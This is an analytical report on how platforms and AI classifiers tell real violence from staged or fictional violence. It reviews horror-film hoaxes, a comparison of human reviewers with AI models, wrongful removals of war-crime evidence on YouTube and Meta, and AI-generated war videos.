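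People got around this by uploading the video to small sites that weren't members and posting links on the large platforms. The shared database contained hashes of pictures and videos, so platforms couldn't use it to detect the links. Five days after the attack, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms find terrorist material, had identified 105 copies of the video and the gunman's manifesto on 26 platforms. Many services also don't scan private messages or closed groups.

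How far a video spreads may depend less on matching than on how many people are determined to spread it. In September 2022, a gunman in Memphis, Tennessee, broadcast part of a series of shootings on Facebook Live. The forum activated the same procedure, but the Memphis footage spread much less than the Buffalo footage. Ofcom attributes the difference mainly to ideology and a small group of dedicated supporters. Two attacks are too few to establish this, especially since the broadcasts differed.

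Matching also repeats any mistake in the original decision. If someone adds a film scene or a lawful news video to a shared database as terrorist footage, every platform that relies on the entry may remove it, much as Meta wrongly removed the video of the church attack in Owo because of a match in its own bank. A correct match identifies the footage but not how a post uses it, so if a platform allows the footage in news reports, someone still has to judge each post. Facebook avoided that problem after Christchurch by banning the video even in news reports and in posts meant to raise awareness.

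## What human reviewers can tell and what they need

When software can't tell whether a killing in a clip is real, a platform can pass the clip to a person. But people are also easy to fool, as the experiments with faces and screams showed. Two horror films of the 1980s became famous because viewers reportedly took their acted killings for murder. In both cases, the evidence that nobody had died came from outside the footage.

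### Two films taken for real killings

*Cannibal Holocaust*, by the Italian director Ruggero Deodato, opened in Milan on February 7, 1980. About half of it is presented as footage shot by a documentary crew before local people in the Amazon killed them. Deodato filmed these scenes with handheld cameras and mostly inexperienced actors. Ten days after the premiere, a magistrate ordered the film's seizure, and Deodato faced an obscenity charge.

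Wax, in *Snuff*, an article for the horror magazine Fangoria, repeats the popular story that prosecutors then charged him with murder and dropped the charge when his actors walked into court. The charge probably never existed. In *Author Nathan Wardinski Talks Dissecting Cannibal Holocaust*, Wardinski, who wrote an academic book about the film, told Rohr that another scholar, Eugenio Ercolani, had checked the court records and found the accusation was "probably nonsense". The dates also make the story less likely, because the French magazine Photo didn't suggest that the deaths were real until January 1981, eleven months after the seizure.

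Magistrates may still have had suspicions. Deodato told Richards, in *A sit down with iconic director Ruggero Deodato!*, that he ended up in court and "had to call the actors" to prove that they hadn't died. One of them, Carl Yorke, has denied being asked to appear. Either way, the decisive evidence was that the actors were alive. Two whose characters die on screen appeared in other films around the same time.

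The crew did kill seven animals. Six of the deaths appear on screen, and the seventh occurred because Deodato shot the monkey's death twice. The Italian courts banned the film over these killings and gave Deodato and several colleagues four-month suspended sentences. Deodato also used archive footage of real executions for a documentary that the characters watch. The film therefore contains acted human deaths, real human deaths and real animal deaths, so a reviewer who labelled all of it "fiction" would mislabel the real deaths.

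British film examiners knew that the animal killings in *Cannibal Holocaust* were real but still changed their minds about whether to cut them. UK law bans the showing of films whose makers treated animals cruelly, but it allows a quick, clean killing. According to BBFC's *Cannibal Holocaust (1979)*, the British Board of Film Classification cut four of the killings in 2001, then decided in 2011 that three of them had been swift. For example, a single blow had severed a turtle's spinal cord, and the examiners attributed the twitching afterwards to reflexes. The only cut they kept was 15 seconds from a scene in which a small mammal struggles and screams. The board acknowledged that disgust and the film's reputation had influenced the earlier cuts more than its policy had, even though its examiners had a written rule and far more time than a content moderator.

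*Flower of Flesh and Blood* is a 42-minute Japanese film from 1985 in which a man dressed as a samurai dismembers a woman. The critic Chris Gore gave the actor Charlie Sheen a copy in 1991, according to Uproxx's *About That Time Charlie Sheen Thought He Watched A Snuff Film*. Sheen thought the murder was real and reported it. The FBI reportedly dropped its inquiry after seeing a making-of documentary that demonstrated the special effects.

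Parts of this story are doubtful too. Wax writes that the FBI and the Japanese police were already investigating when Sheen came forward. Charles Balun, an early distributor whom the FBI supposedly investigated, said the agency never contacted him and called the affair an urban myth. If the usual account is right, the making-of film settled the question by showing how the crew had faked the injuries, a process the finished film was designed to hide.

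In 1992, a British court fined a man £600 for importing the same film. The prosecution accepted that it showed no actual killing but argued that the simulation was convincing enough to look like one, so proof that the woman was unharmed was no defence to that argument.

### When the police expected a hoax

In 1976 a distributor, Allan Shackleton, added a new ending to an unreleased horror film. In the new ending, the crew seems to murder a woman after the director has finished shooting. Shackleton removed the credits and renamed the film *Snuff*, a word for films of real murders made for sale. According to *A Murder Mystery in Black and Blue*, the FBI investigated for a month before the killing was ruled to be quite clearly simulated.

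False alarms like this can make people dismiss footage of a real killing. In May 2012 Luka Magnotta, a Canadian, posted an 11-minute video of himself stabbing and dismembering the body of Jun Lin, a student he had murdered. Several viewers told the police. Wax reports that officers dismissed the complaints, largely because they had spent years chasing hoaxes, and took the video seriously only after body parts arrived at the offices of political parties.

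The video also had several of the usual signs of fiction. Magnotta had cut between several camera angles and added a title screen and a pop song. Someone who relied on cuts and music, or who thought such videos were rarely real, would have leaned towards judging it "performed".

### What a reviewer sees in two minutes

A court can summon an actor and the FBI can track down a making-of film, but a content reviewer may have only the post itself. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, describe the job as professional reviewers do it for brand safety, the business of keeping advertisements away from videos that would embarrass the advertiser. For each video, a reviewer went through these steps:

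1. Read the text that came with the video and looked at the thumbnail.
2. Watched the whole video with sound, or only the first 60 seconds if it was longer.
3. Decided whether it belonged in a risk category, such as "death, injury and military conflict".
4. If it did, recorded whether the evidence was in the text, the picture, the speech or a combination.

A senior colleague then checked a sample of the decisions. Reviewing all 1,500 videos cost $974, or about 65 cents each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that pays for about two minutes of work per video, including watching it.

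Levi and colleagues gave the AI models in their study the title, description, thumbnail and video, to match what human moderators see. These inputs didn't include the account's earlier posts, earlier copies of the footage, or any record of who filmed it and when. Moderators often need those facts to tell a real stabbing from an acted one, although an advertiser who wants to avoid all violence doesn't need them.

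The 60-second limit may also hide important context in longer videos, as Levi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a student film opens with a beating and names its cast at the end, a reviewer who stops after a minute won't see the credits.

### People and models on the same videos

The study compared the reviewers with six models. The table gives the results for the category for death, injury and conflict, which had 500 videos: 276 that belonged there and 224 that didn't. The share of harmless videos flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall, but the cost covers all 1,500 videos in the study.

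| | Precision | Recall | Harmless videos flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.96 | about 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 | 0.95 | about 19% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.88 | 0.91 | about 15% | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.92 | about 18% | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.89 | 0.76 | about 12% | $459 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.72 | about 9% | $25 |
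| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.64 | about 5% | $419 |

The best Gemini model found almost as much of the violent material as people did, but it wrongly flagged several times as many harmless videos. The scoring method may be partly responsible. The models answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each category, and a single "yes" was enough to flag the video. If a model has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of ten such questions, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless videos.

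GPT-4o missed more than a third of the violent videos, perhaps because it received still frames while Gemini received the video file. A program chose the frames by looking for changes of shot, which are common in feature films. A witness's phone video may be one continuous shot, so the program could have picked very few frames from it and left out the violence. Levi and colleagues suggest more generally that Gemini gained from processing whole videos. Adding pictures to the text raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 in this category from 0.79 to 0.91, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.77 to 0.76.

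The human advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The human scores came from a senior colleague's check of a sample, while the models were scored on every video against labels that mostly came from the reviewers. If a reviewer mislabeled a video outside the sample, a model that got it right was marked wrong. Levi and colleagues also work for Zefr, a brand-safety company. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

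A video featuring Dexter, a fictional serial killer, shows how easily this kind of mistake could arise. All six models put it in the category for death and injury, the reviewer left it out, and the senior colleague sided with the models. Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that models can use knowledge about the world, but a model could have reached the same answer from a knife and some blood, without recognising the character. The reviewer may have recognised him and decided that fiction didn't count. Under a rule against real violence, the reviewer would have been right and all six models wrong.

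The models' other mistakes often came from single words. Two of them classified a lawn-care video called "grass dealer" as drug content, and all six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. A gaming video with a title such as "I killed my whole team" could be misclassified as violent in the same way. The models were generally worse in languages other than English, which made up about two-thirds of the collection.

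None of this measures how well people or models separate real harm from acted harm, because the category covers both. The researchers also excluded extremely graphic videos from the collection. People beat every model on PolicyShiftBench as well, where some policies treat fiction differently, but they too could judge only from the picture.

Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are violent and that Gemini 2.0 Flash performs as it did in the study. It would flag 95 of the violent videos and about 1,890 harmless ones. Running the model and having people check only the flagged videos would cost about $1,660, compared with about $6,500 for people to check all 10,000. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's, this approach would catch about 91% of the violent videos, compared with 96%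 for people alone. The model might flag a smaller share of harmless videos among ordinary uploads, since those in the study may have been unusually hard to classify.

### What appeals and restorations leave out

Meta's statistics on violent and graphic content cover real traffic, but they don't separate real violence from fiction, so they can't be used to measure how often one is mistaken for the other. Meta reports how much of this content people see, how much it acted on, how much of that it found before anyone complained, how many decisions users appealed and how much content it later restored.

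The number of posts Meta restores is a poor substitute for an error rate. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 1,000 film scenes in one month, and 100 of the people who posted them appeal and win. The next month it wrongly removes 100 witnesses' videos, and all the witnesses appeal and win. Both months have 100 restorations, although the first had ten times as many mistakes and the second did more damage to the public record. Meta also restores some posts without an appeal, when circumstances change or when it finds a problem itself.

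A removal can be wrong even if the appeal against it fails, as the Al-Shifa case showed. Meta's overall accuracy figures don't separate fictional from real content, and neither do the error rates for automated moderation that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report.

To find out how often reviewers confuse real harm and fiction, a platform would have to take a random sample of decisions on violent clips, including clips it left up, and have specialists trace where each clip came from. It could then count how often reviewers recognised real harm, dismissed real harm as fiction, recognised fiction, and mistook fiction for real harm.

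### What the work does to reviewers

Levi and colleagues give the strain on reviewers as one reason to automate the work, and cite interview-based research by Ruth Spence and others on its psychological effects. Such interviews can describe the harm in detail but can't measure how common it is. Staged violence can upset someone who believes it is real, as Sheen apparently did. A reviewer who learns at the start that a clip comes from a known film at least won't believe that.

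A filter reduces total reviewing but can make each remaining shift worse. In the example above, reviewers who check everything find violence in 1% of their videos, while those who check only flagged videos find it in almost 5%. Someone who reviews 250 videos a day would see about twelve violent ones instead of two or three.

Blurring the picture or muting the sound would make reviewing easier to bear, but it would also remove evidence, such as a cry off camera or the turtle's neck that the British examiners had to look at closely. A reasonable compromise is to first show reviewers a blurred, silent preview and the source information, and let them reveal the rest only if the decision depends on it.

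Replacing all reviewers would spare them this, and the cost figures give companies a strong reason to try. But if nobody checked the Gemini model from the example, all 1,890 false alarms would stand unless the people who posted the videos appealed, and a person would have to hear those appeals.

### The minimum a reviewer needs

These cases suggest a short list of what should be on the screen, or one click away.

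| Information | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full clip, with sound and slow playback | Credits may come at the end, and the manner of a death may take several viewings to establish |
| The rule, marked as depending on reality, appearance or use | The Dexter clip breaks a rule about depictions and keeps one about real violence |
| Title, caption and speech, translated, with the time of any edit | The user in the Owo case added the disputed hashtags after posting |
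| Matches with known films, games and earlier uploads, down to the scene | *Cannibal Holocaust* contains both acted and real deaths |
| The account's earlier posts | A film student's rehearsals and a run of staged rescues point in opposite directions |
| What viewers wrote when they reported it | Someone may have recognised the victim, the street or the actor |
| The claimed time and place, with any news reports or other angles | A public attack usually leaves other traces |
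| An "unclear" button and a specialist to receive the clip | Two minutes won't settle every case |

The platform should show reviewers the classifier's score only after they have answered, because a reviewer who sees 0.96 before watching may simply agree with it.

The reviewer should first consider whether someone in the clip might still be in danger, because that case has to go to an emergency team before anyone is sure that it is real. If nobody seems to be in danger, the reviewer should next check whether the rule depends on how the clip looks or on whether the harm is real. This can save time, because only a rule about reality requires a search for the source. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer should answer "unclear".

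A specialist needs resources that the first reviewer lacks, such as time to contact a distributor, a film-maker or the local police. The first reviewer could probably identify a clip from *Flower of Flesh and Blood* by matching it to the released film. If someone had cropped the clip too heavily for it to match, the specialist could still find the making-of documentary.

Magnotta's video would have been harder. Its images would not have matched any film, but a search on the sound might have pointed to *American Psycho*, a film about a serial killer that Wax says opens with the same song. A reviewer who saw only "matches a horror film" could have closed the case. They would have had good reason to escalate it if they had known that only the music matched, that several viewers had reported a murder, and that the video's maker was already notorious for filming himself torturing animals.

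## Errors in service: fiction removed, real footage removed, fakes believed

Platforms rarely explain their mistakes in detail. Outsiders can usually find out what a clip showed and whether the platform restored it, but they often have to infer whether the cause was the rule, the training data, the evidence, the threshold or the review. The Oversight Board's cases are the best documented because the Board can question Meta.

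### Robots and fake wounds

In August 2019 YouTube removed videos of remote-controlled robots fighting each other, a sport that the television show *BattleBots* made popular. In its notices, YouTube cited its ban on "deliberate infliction of animal suffering", which covers cockfighting. According to Gizmodo's *YouTube Concedes Robot Fight Videos Are Not Actually Animal Cruelty*, one video showed a match between Speed Wedge and Ubersaw. Sarah Pohorecky, a robot builder, estimated that 10 to 15 builders had lost videos.

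Tangermann's *YouTube Accidentally Removed Robot Battle Videos for “Animal Cruelty”* quotes a YouTube spokesperson who said the removals were "in error" and that no policy prohibited robot fights. Anyone watching could see that the fighters were machines, so neither the policy nor the footage explains the mistake. Builders blamed a badly trained classifier, though Gizmodo pointed out that a person might have made the decisions.

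If a classifier removed the robot-fight videos, a confound might explain the mistake. Videos of cockfights show two small, fast bodies attacking each other in an enclosure, and a classifier could learn that arrangement without learning to recognise a bird. But *YouTube removes videos of robots fighting for 'animal cruelty'* (Cuthbertson, 2019) mentions hundreds of channels devoted to robot contests, and a classifier that treated every robot fight as cruelty would probably have affected more than 10 to 15 builders. YouTube restored the videos after the builders complained publicly, and it restored Pohorecky's without notice.

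Special-effects make-up is harder to judge, because a picture of a well-made fake wound shows little sign that the wound is fake. Sarah McCracken, a Scottish make-up artist, posted a photograph of a heart-shaped scar she had created on her arm. SWNS, a British news agency, reported that users complained she was promoting self-harm. Facebook sent her a message about where to get help and closed her page the next day, although she said the page was clearly marked as a special-effects business. SWNS mentions user complaints but no classifier, so the most likely failure is that nobody checked the rest of the page. Facebook later reinstated the page, but McCracken was still asking people for copies of her lost photographs.

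Facebook also removed a photographer's pictures of children posing in scenes from the zombie series *The Walking Dead*, including one of children posed as dead in a pile. It blocked her from using her page for 72 hours, then allowed the pictures back with a disclaimer, according to ATTN:.

In the weeks before Halloween 2020, TikTok repeatedly removed videos by the singer and make-up artist Laura Winehouse for "promoting violence, self-harm and suicide". *Laura Winehouse's Story (a singer and makeup artist with 2k followers)* (Montoya, 2020) presents her account as part of a petition against TikTok, so it gives only one side. Winehouse says she also received a warning during a live broadcast in which she was putting on make-up to look as if she had lost an eye. If so, the warning came while viewers could watch her create the wound, which is strong evidence that it was fake.

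Human review doesn't always catch such mistakes. In August 2020 Charlie White, a YouTuber with almost six million subscribers, posted his reaction to a Russian dashcam clip from 2014. In it, a driver stops in front of a van and gets out to shout at the people inside. Four of them, dressed as cartoon animals, climb out and hit him with their furry paws, according to Tubefilter. YouTube removed White's video for "graphic content with intent to shock", gave his channel a strike (a formal penalty), and rejected his appeal. After he complained to his audience, YouTube reversed the decision and apologised, according to Techdirt.

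Many viewers suspected that the attack was staged for laughs, but nobody has established whether it was. YouTube didn't need to know, because the man appears uninjured and the clip isn't graphic. YouTube misjudged what was visible in the clip and didn't correct the mistake on appeal, as it should have.

### Syrian war videos on YouTube

The war in Syria produced hundreds of thousands of amateur videos on YouTube, according to Arab News' *History of Syria’s war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017). In the summer of 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist propaganda. By August, more than 75% of the videos it removed for violent extremism came down before any user had reported them. Groups that had been documenting the war then began losing their videos and channels.

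Kayyali and Althaibani report in *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* that the Violations Documentation Center, founded by Syrian human rights advocates in 2011, lost access to its channel of more than 32,000 videos. The Center regained access to the videos, but the channel was still closed to the public when they wrote. They stress the legal value of such footage. On August 15, 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant that relied mostly on videos and social media posts about war crimes in Libya. In April 2017, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had told the media that evidence of chemical attacks, including videos, was fake. Investigators need the videos to test such a claim.

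Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'* describes how YouTube removed the news outlet's own video of Egyptian soldiers apparently carrying out executions, then upheld the removal on appeal. YouTube restored air strike videos posted by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, but restricted them to adults. Some of the same videos stayed up on the page of the US military's Central Command.

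YouTube told Middle East Eye that its software only flagged videos and that trained staff decided what to do with them. If that was true of these videos, people approved the removals, so both the software and the review failed. Both could have failed even if they correctly classified the violence as real, because an Islamic State video and a monitoring group's copy of it can contain the same frames and differ in who posted them and why. A better detector of real harm would not have prevented the mistake, since it would have labelled both videos "real".

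Nobody has a reliable count of the channels affected. In August 2017, Middle East Eye wrote that dozens of accounts were thought to be gone. In November, The Intercept (2017) wrote that YouTube had shut down 900 groups and individuals "almost overnight". The higher figure may include later removals, but the gap is too large to accept it without a list of the channels. By March 2021, YouTube had deleted hundreds of thousands of Syrian activists' videos since 2017, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

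The pandemic further weakened human review. In March 2020 YouTube, Facebook and Twitter warned that they might remove content by mistake because they had emptied their offices and were relying more on software. Taipei Times (2020) reported that a Syrian named Razzouk, who had filmed protests and attacks by government forces, had lost more than a dozen videos by June.

### Counting lost evidence

In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked every Facebook, Twitter and YouTube link it had used since 2007 to support allegations of abuse. At least 619 of the 5,396 links, or 11%, no longer worked, according to its report *Video Unavailable*. The error messages generally didn't explain why, so some uploaders may have deleted their posts themselves or made them private.

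In 2015 the US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State posted a YouTube video of an air strike near Mosul, in Iraq, and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi who watched it, recognised his own home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The footage was real, but its caption was false. The coalition, not YouTube, removed the video in November 2016 after a journalist, Azmat Khan, asked about it, but she and her colleague had kept a copy.

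Mnemonic, a nonprofit that archives footage of human rights violations, has larger counts. It saves its own copies, so it can check how many of the originals have disappeared.

| Archive and platform | Items saved by June 2020 | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, YouTube | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syria, Twitter | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemen, YouTube | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
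| Yemen, Twitter | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These shares also combine removals by platforms with deletions by users, and some of the platforms' removals may have been correct. But the shares also leave out videos that software blocked before anyone could save them. Mnemonic has also supported successful requests to reinstate 650,357 pieces of content. That figure is better evidence of error, because the platforms must have decided they could host the content after all.

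People can ask for a removed video to be restored only if they know it existed. Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that Amnesty International concluded had killed at least 55 civilians. The next day it was gone, but he later found that Mnemonic had a copy. A European police investigator told Human Rights Watch that posts people have seen almost always leave traces, such as comments about them. Footage that software blocks during upload may leave no such traces.

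Human Rights Watch therefore wants platforms to preserve what they remove and pass possible evidence to an independent archive. International investigators can't compel a company to hand over a video the way national police can. An archive would also make mistaken removals less harmful, because a platform could hide footage of a massacre from the public without destroying the record.

### Lower thresholds in Israel and Gaza

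After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for removing content under its rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment, according to the Oversight Board's summary of two decisions that December. Meta wanted to remove more of the violent material flooding its platforms when it might not have enough reviewers.

Lowering the removal threshold does more damage in a war than in an ordinary week. Suppose people in a region normally post 10,000 permitted graphic clips a week, and a classifier wrongly removes 1% of them, or 100. If war breaks out and witnesses post 50,000 such clips in a week, the usual threshold would produce 500 mistakes. If the platform lowers the threshold and the share of permitted clips removed rises to 10%, it would make 5,000 mistakes, 50 times as many as before the war. The extra removals are clips that score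 between the old and new thresholds, where the classifier is less certain.

One example seems to be the video of injured and lifeless children at Al-Shifa Hospital, which Meta's software removed that November. The rule bans videos that show internal organs. Meta's staff couldn't tell for certain whether this one did, and called it "borderline". But the score was high enough for the software to reject the user's appeal as well, so the software might also have removed the video under the old threshold. The Oversight Board doesn't give the score, so the case is weaker evidence against the lower threshold than it first appears.

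The rule was also at fault. Meta told the Board that the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs had been visible, because its caption condemned the attack. The introduction to Meta's policy supports that view, but the rule bans all such videos outside medical settings, and Meta tells reviewers to follow the letter of its bans. The Board found no sign that the software could apply a warning screen instead of removing a video when the caption condemned the violence. If organs had been visible, an accurate detector would still have led to the video's removal.

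To limit the harm, Meta didn't give users strikes when its matching software removed their posts. After restoring the Al-Shifa video, it also added the video to a bank that keeps identical copies up behind a warning screen, so that the correction would spread to copies as a mistake would. The Board approved of the screen but objected to Meta excluding the video from recommendations to adults.

The companion case concerned a Facebook video of people being led away as hostages, apparently by Hamas. According to Meta's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023), the caption condemned the attack and asked people to share the video so the world could see it. Meta first removed the video under its rule on dangerous organisations, then restored it with a warning screen. Nobody disputed that the video was real or that the uploader opposed what it showed.

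The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures. It distinguished the days after October 7, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities, from November, when Gaza residents' videos were an important source of news. PBS reported that Meta still hadn't restored its thresholds two months after the attack.

### Removals since 2025

Meta has continued to remove real footage by mistake, including in places where it hasn't announced lower thresholds. Meta's *Footage of Massacres in Syria* (2025) concerns a graphic video whose caption accused the "criminal Party of Satan", apparently Hezbollah, of taking part in massacres. Meta removed the video and, in this case too, reviewed its decision only after the Board raised the matter. It then found that the removal was a mistake and restored the video with a warning screen.

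Four more examples come from the Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026). Users posted the videos in August and September 2025, and Meta reversed all four removals.

| What the video showed | Why Meta restored it |
|---|---|
| People burned in a gas truck explosion in Mexico City, with advice about first aid | No blistering, redness or weeping fluid |
| Other victims, apparently of the same explosion | The picture darkens, which hides the injuries |
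| A Ukrainian soldier's slit throat, in a news report about his torture in captivity | The rule allows *still images* of this injury behind a warning screen |
| A person peeling skin from their hand, posted by a dermatology teacher in Brazil | Surface flesh only, with no muscle or bone visible |

All four decisions depended on details of the picture, not on whether the injury was real. The Ukrainian report was a video, but Meta decided that its more lenient rule for still images applied because the video showed the wound in photographs. A classifier would have to recognise a photograph inside a video to reach the same decision. The Board doesn't say whether software or people removed the posts.

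The Board had earlier asked Meta to allow graphic videos that document human rights abuses, with a warning screen. Meta chose to keep removing them by default and to make exceptions when a case reaches its specialists. This simplifies the decision for the ordinary reviewer, who doesn't have to judge an uploader's purpose in two minutes. But a witness's video can come down even when everyone has followed the rules, and it will return only if someone escalates it.

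### Game clips and borrowed wounds

Fakes can mislead viewers without any new technology. People have posted recordings of Arma 3, a realistic military game by the Czech studio Bohemia Interactive, as footage of real wars, including the one in Ukraine. In November 2022 the studio warned about such clips and listed low resolution, exaggerated camera shake, darkness and missing sound as common signs, because uploaders use them to hide the game's flaws. But viewers may take the first three as signs that a frightened witness was filming on a phone.

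The studio reported the clips to platforms, but new ones appeared faster than old ones came down, so it turned to news agencies and fact-checkers. Moderation fails here mainly because it lacks evidence. Matching software can't recognise newly recorded gameplay, a gore classifier is unlikely to react to a distant missile, and a false caption about the source removes the easiest clue.

A genuine photograph of make-up can deceive people in the same way. Someone in Nigeria posted on Facebook asking for prayers for a woman whose eye seemed to be hanging from its socket, and people shared the post more than 2,000 times. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check searched for earlier copies of the picture and found it on the account of a make-up artist in Port Harcourt, who had posted it in October 2019 to advertise her work.

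An Instagram post presented footage of a make-up artist applying fake blood as proof that "crisis actors" were faking casualties in Gaza. PolitiFact traced the footage to a 2017 report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World about Mariam Salah, who was working on a film set in Gaza. The footage was authentic and showed fake wounds, but it was not evidence of whether people in other videos were hurt.

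### The AI video of Haifa

On June 15, 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and smoke. Text on the video presented it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and several commenters recognised it as AI, but the post received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, documents how each of Meta's safeguards failed.

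| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automatic "AI Info" label | Meta could apply it only to still images |
| Disclosure by the uploader | The uploader didn't mention AI |
| User reports | Six people made nine reports, but the software didn't send the post to a reviewer |
| Outside fact-checkers | A classifier put the post in their queue the same day, but nobody reached it |
| Matching with a debunked copy | The news agency AFP had debunked a very similar video, but the added text may have prevented a match |
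| Crisis measures | Active, but the software kept its usual models and thresholds |
| Meta's policy team | Examined the post only after the Board chose the case, then decided it was too late for a label |

Lowering the threshold for graphic violence, as Meta had done in 2023, would hardly have helped, because the video showed no injuries. The misinformation classifier flagged the post, but Meta had neither enough people to act on the flag nor a way to label the video without them.

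The Board agreed with Meta that the video didn't have to come down, since it was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. But it ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which warns people about AI content that could seriously mislead the public. Some members thought a label wasn't enough, because it doesn't stop Meta's systems from recommending a video.

Nine reports about the video had not led Meta to remove it, but Meta eventually did so for a different reason. After the Board asked who was running the page, Meta investigated and found that the page's administrators had misrepresented their identity and broken rules on artificially boosting engagement. Meta disabled three accounts, which took down the page and everything on it. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars program.

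The Board also asked Meta to build better detectors for AI video and sound, attach provenance records to the output of its own AI tools, and apply its strongest labels much more often. WITNESS, a human rights group that had submitted comments on the case, welcomed the decision but said the failures were continuing in current conflicts.

A fabricated video can also show a real event. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The prison had been attacked, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated. A moderator who checked only for news reports of an attack would have found them and passed the video as genuine. In early 2026, during the US operation to capture Venezuela's president and mass protests in Iran, the Board also observed people dismissing authentic footage as fabricated.

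Moderation can fail even when AI-generated violence deceives nobody. A YouTube channel called Woman Shot A.I. posted only videos of women being shot, all made with Google's Veo generator and visibly watermarked. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* reports that YouTube removed the channel after the outlet asked about it. Software could have recognised the videos as AI-generated from the watermark alone, so the failure was in finding graphic violence or acting on it.

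Moderation of violent content can even remove warnings about fakes. In 2026 TikTok took down a video in which the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact gave advice about wartime misinformation. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, automated systems had identified the video as "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok rejected an appeal. TikTok lifted the penalty on Full Fact's account only after someone at the organisation completed a quiz about the rules.

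### Staged rescues

A staged animal rescue can injure a real animal even though the rescue story is false. A fact-checker who proved that the rescuer had trapped the kitten could correctly rate the video "false". A platform that treats false stories as misinformation might then label the video and leave it up, although the more serious problem is cruelty. A classifier that equated "staged" with "fictional" would make a worse mistake, because it would treat the staging, which is evidence of the crime, as a reason to leave the video alone.

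YouTube already bans rescues that endanger the animal, so the difficulty is usually proving that a rescue was staged. As with the Haifa page, the account can provide more evidence than the post. A person may come across one trapped kitten by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation when an account finds a new animal in trouble every week and always has a camera ready.

### The Instagram flood of February 2025

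On February 26, 2025, Instagram users around the world found their short-video feeds, called Reels, full of real fights, injuries and deaths. Meta apologised and said it had "fixed an error" that caused Instagram to recommend videos it shouldn't have. Meta hasn't publicly explained the error.

Matthew Furman, who ran more than 40 pages of graphic videos, told CBS News that Instagram had changed its algorithm. He said posts from a few months earlier were suddenly going viral, and he estimated that he gained 200,000 followers that day. If he is right about the old posts, a fault in recommendation is more likely than a failure to detect new uploads. But Furman saw only his own statistics and was guessing at the cause. There is no direct evidence of a connection to Meta's decision early that year to raise its removal thresholds in the United States, and a change limited to the United States wouldn't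 easily explain a flood in other countries.

Detection was unreliable. Between February and April, CBS News found more than 600 accounts that presented real violence as short meme videos. One account posted two car-crash videos on the same day, each showing a person thrown by the impact, but only one got a warning screen. Instagram also recommended more than 300 accounts that had posts behind such screens, although Meta says its policy is not to recommend violent content. The classifier had correctly flagged those posts, but Instagram still recommended the accounts.

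### How common such errors are

People noticed these cases because they were absurd, tragic or widely viewed, so we can't use them to estimate how often each error happens. YouTube corrected White's strike after he complained to millions of subscribers, but a student film-maker with 50 followers may lose a video without anyone hearing of it. The Oversight Board's decisions aren't a random sample either, because it chooses cases that raise important questions.

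Facebook's figures for January to March 2020, which Human Rights Watch compiled, are consistent with a wide range of error rates. Facebook acted on 25.5 million pieces of graphic violence. Users appealed 479,700 of those decisions, or about 2%, and Facebook restored 119,500 posts as a result, a quarter of the appeals. The error rate was about 0.5% if every decision that nobody appealed was correct, and 25%, or more than six million mistakes, if those decisions were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably between the two, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

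In the same months, Facebook restored 22,900 pieces of "terrorist propaganda" after an appeal and 199,200 without one. For graphic violence, it restored only 1,500 without an appeal. It may have made fewer mistakes about graphic violence, or it may not have searched for them in the same way.

There isn't even a comparable count of fakes that people believed. According to the Board, the BBC found that three AI-generated videos of the Israel-Iran war had received more than 100 million views. But view counts include people who recognised the fake, as several commenters did under the Haifa video, and people who scrolled past without forming an opinion.

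## How general-purpose AI models judge real and fictional harm

People who can't tell whether a violent video is real often ask a chatbot. On X, they can tag xAI's chatbot Grok, which usually replies under the post within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

To handle a violent clip well, a general-purpose model has to detect the act, infer whether it really happened, apply whatever rule covers it, and report uncertainty when the evidence is too weak. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, the high F1 that Mokhtari and colleagues measured reflects only the ability to detect the act.

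### Real violence described as a joke or a stunt

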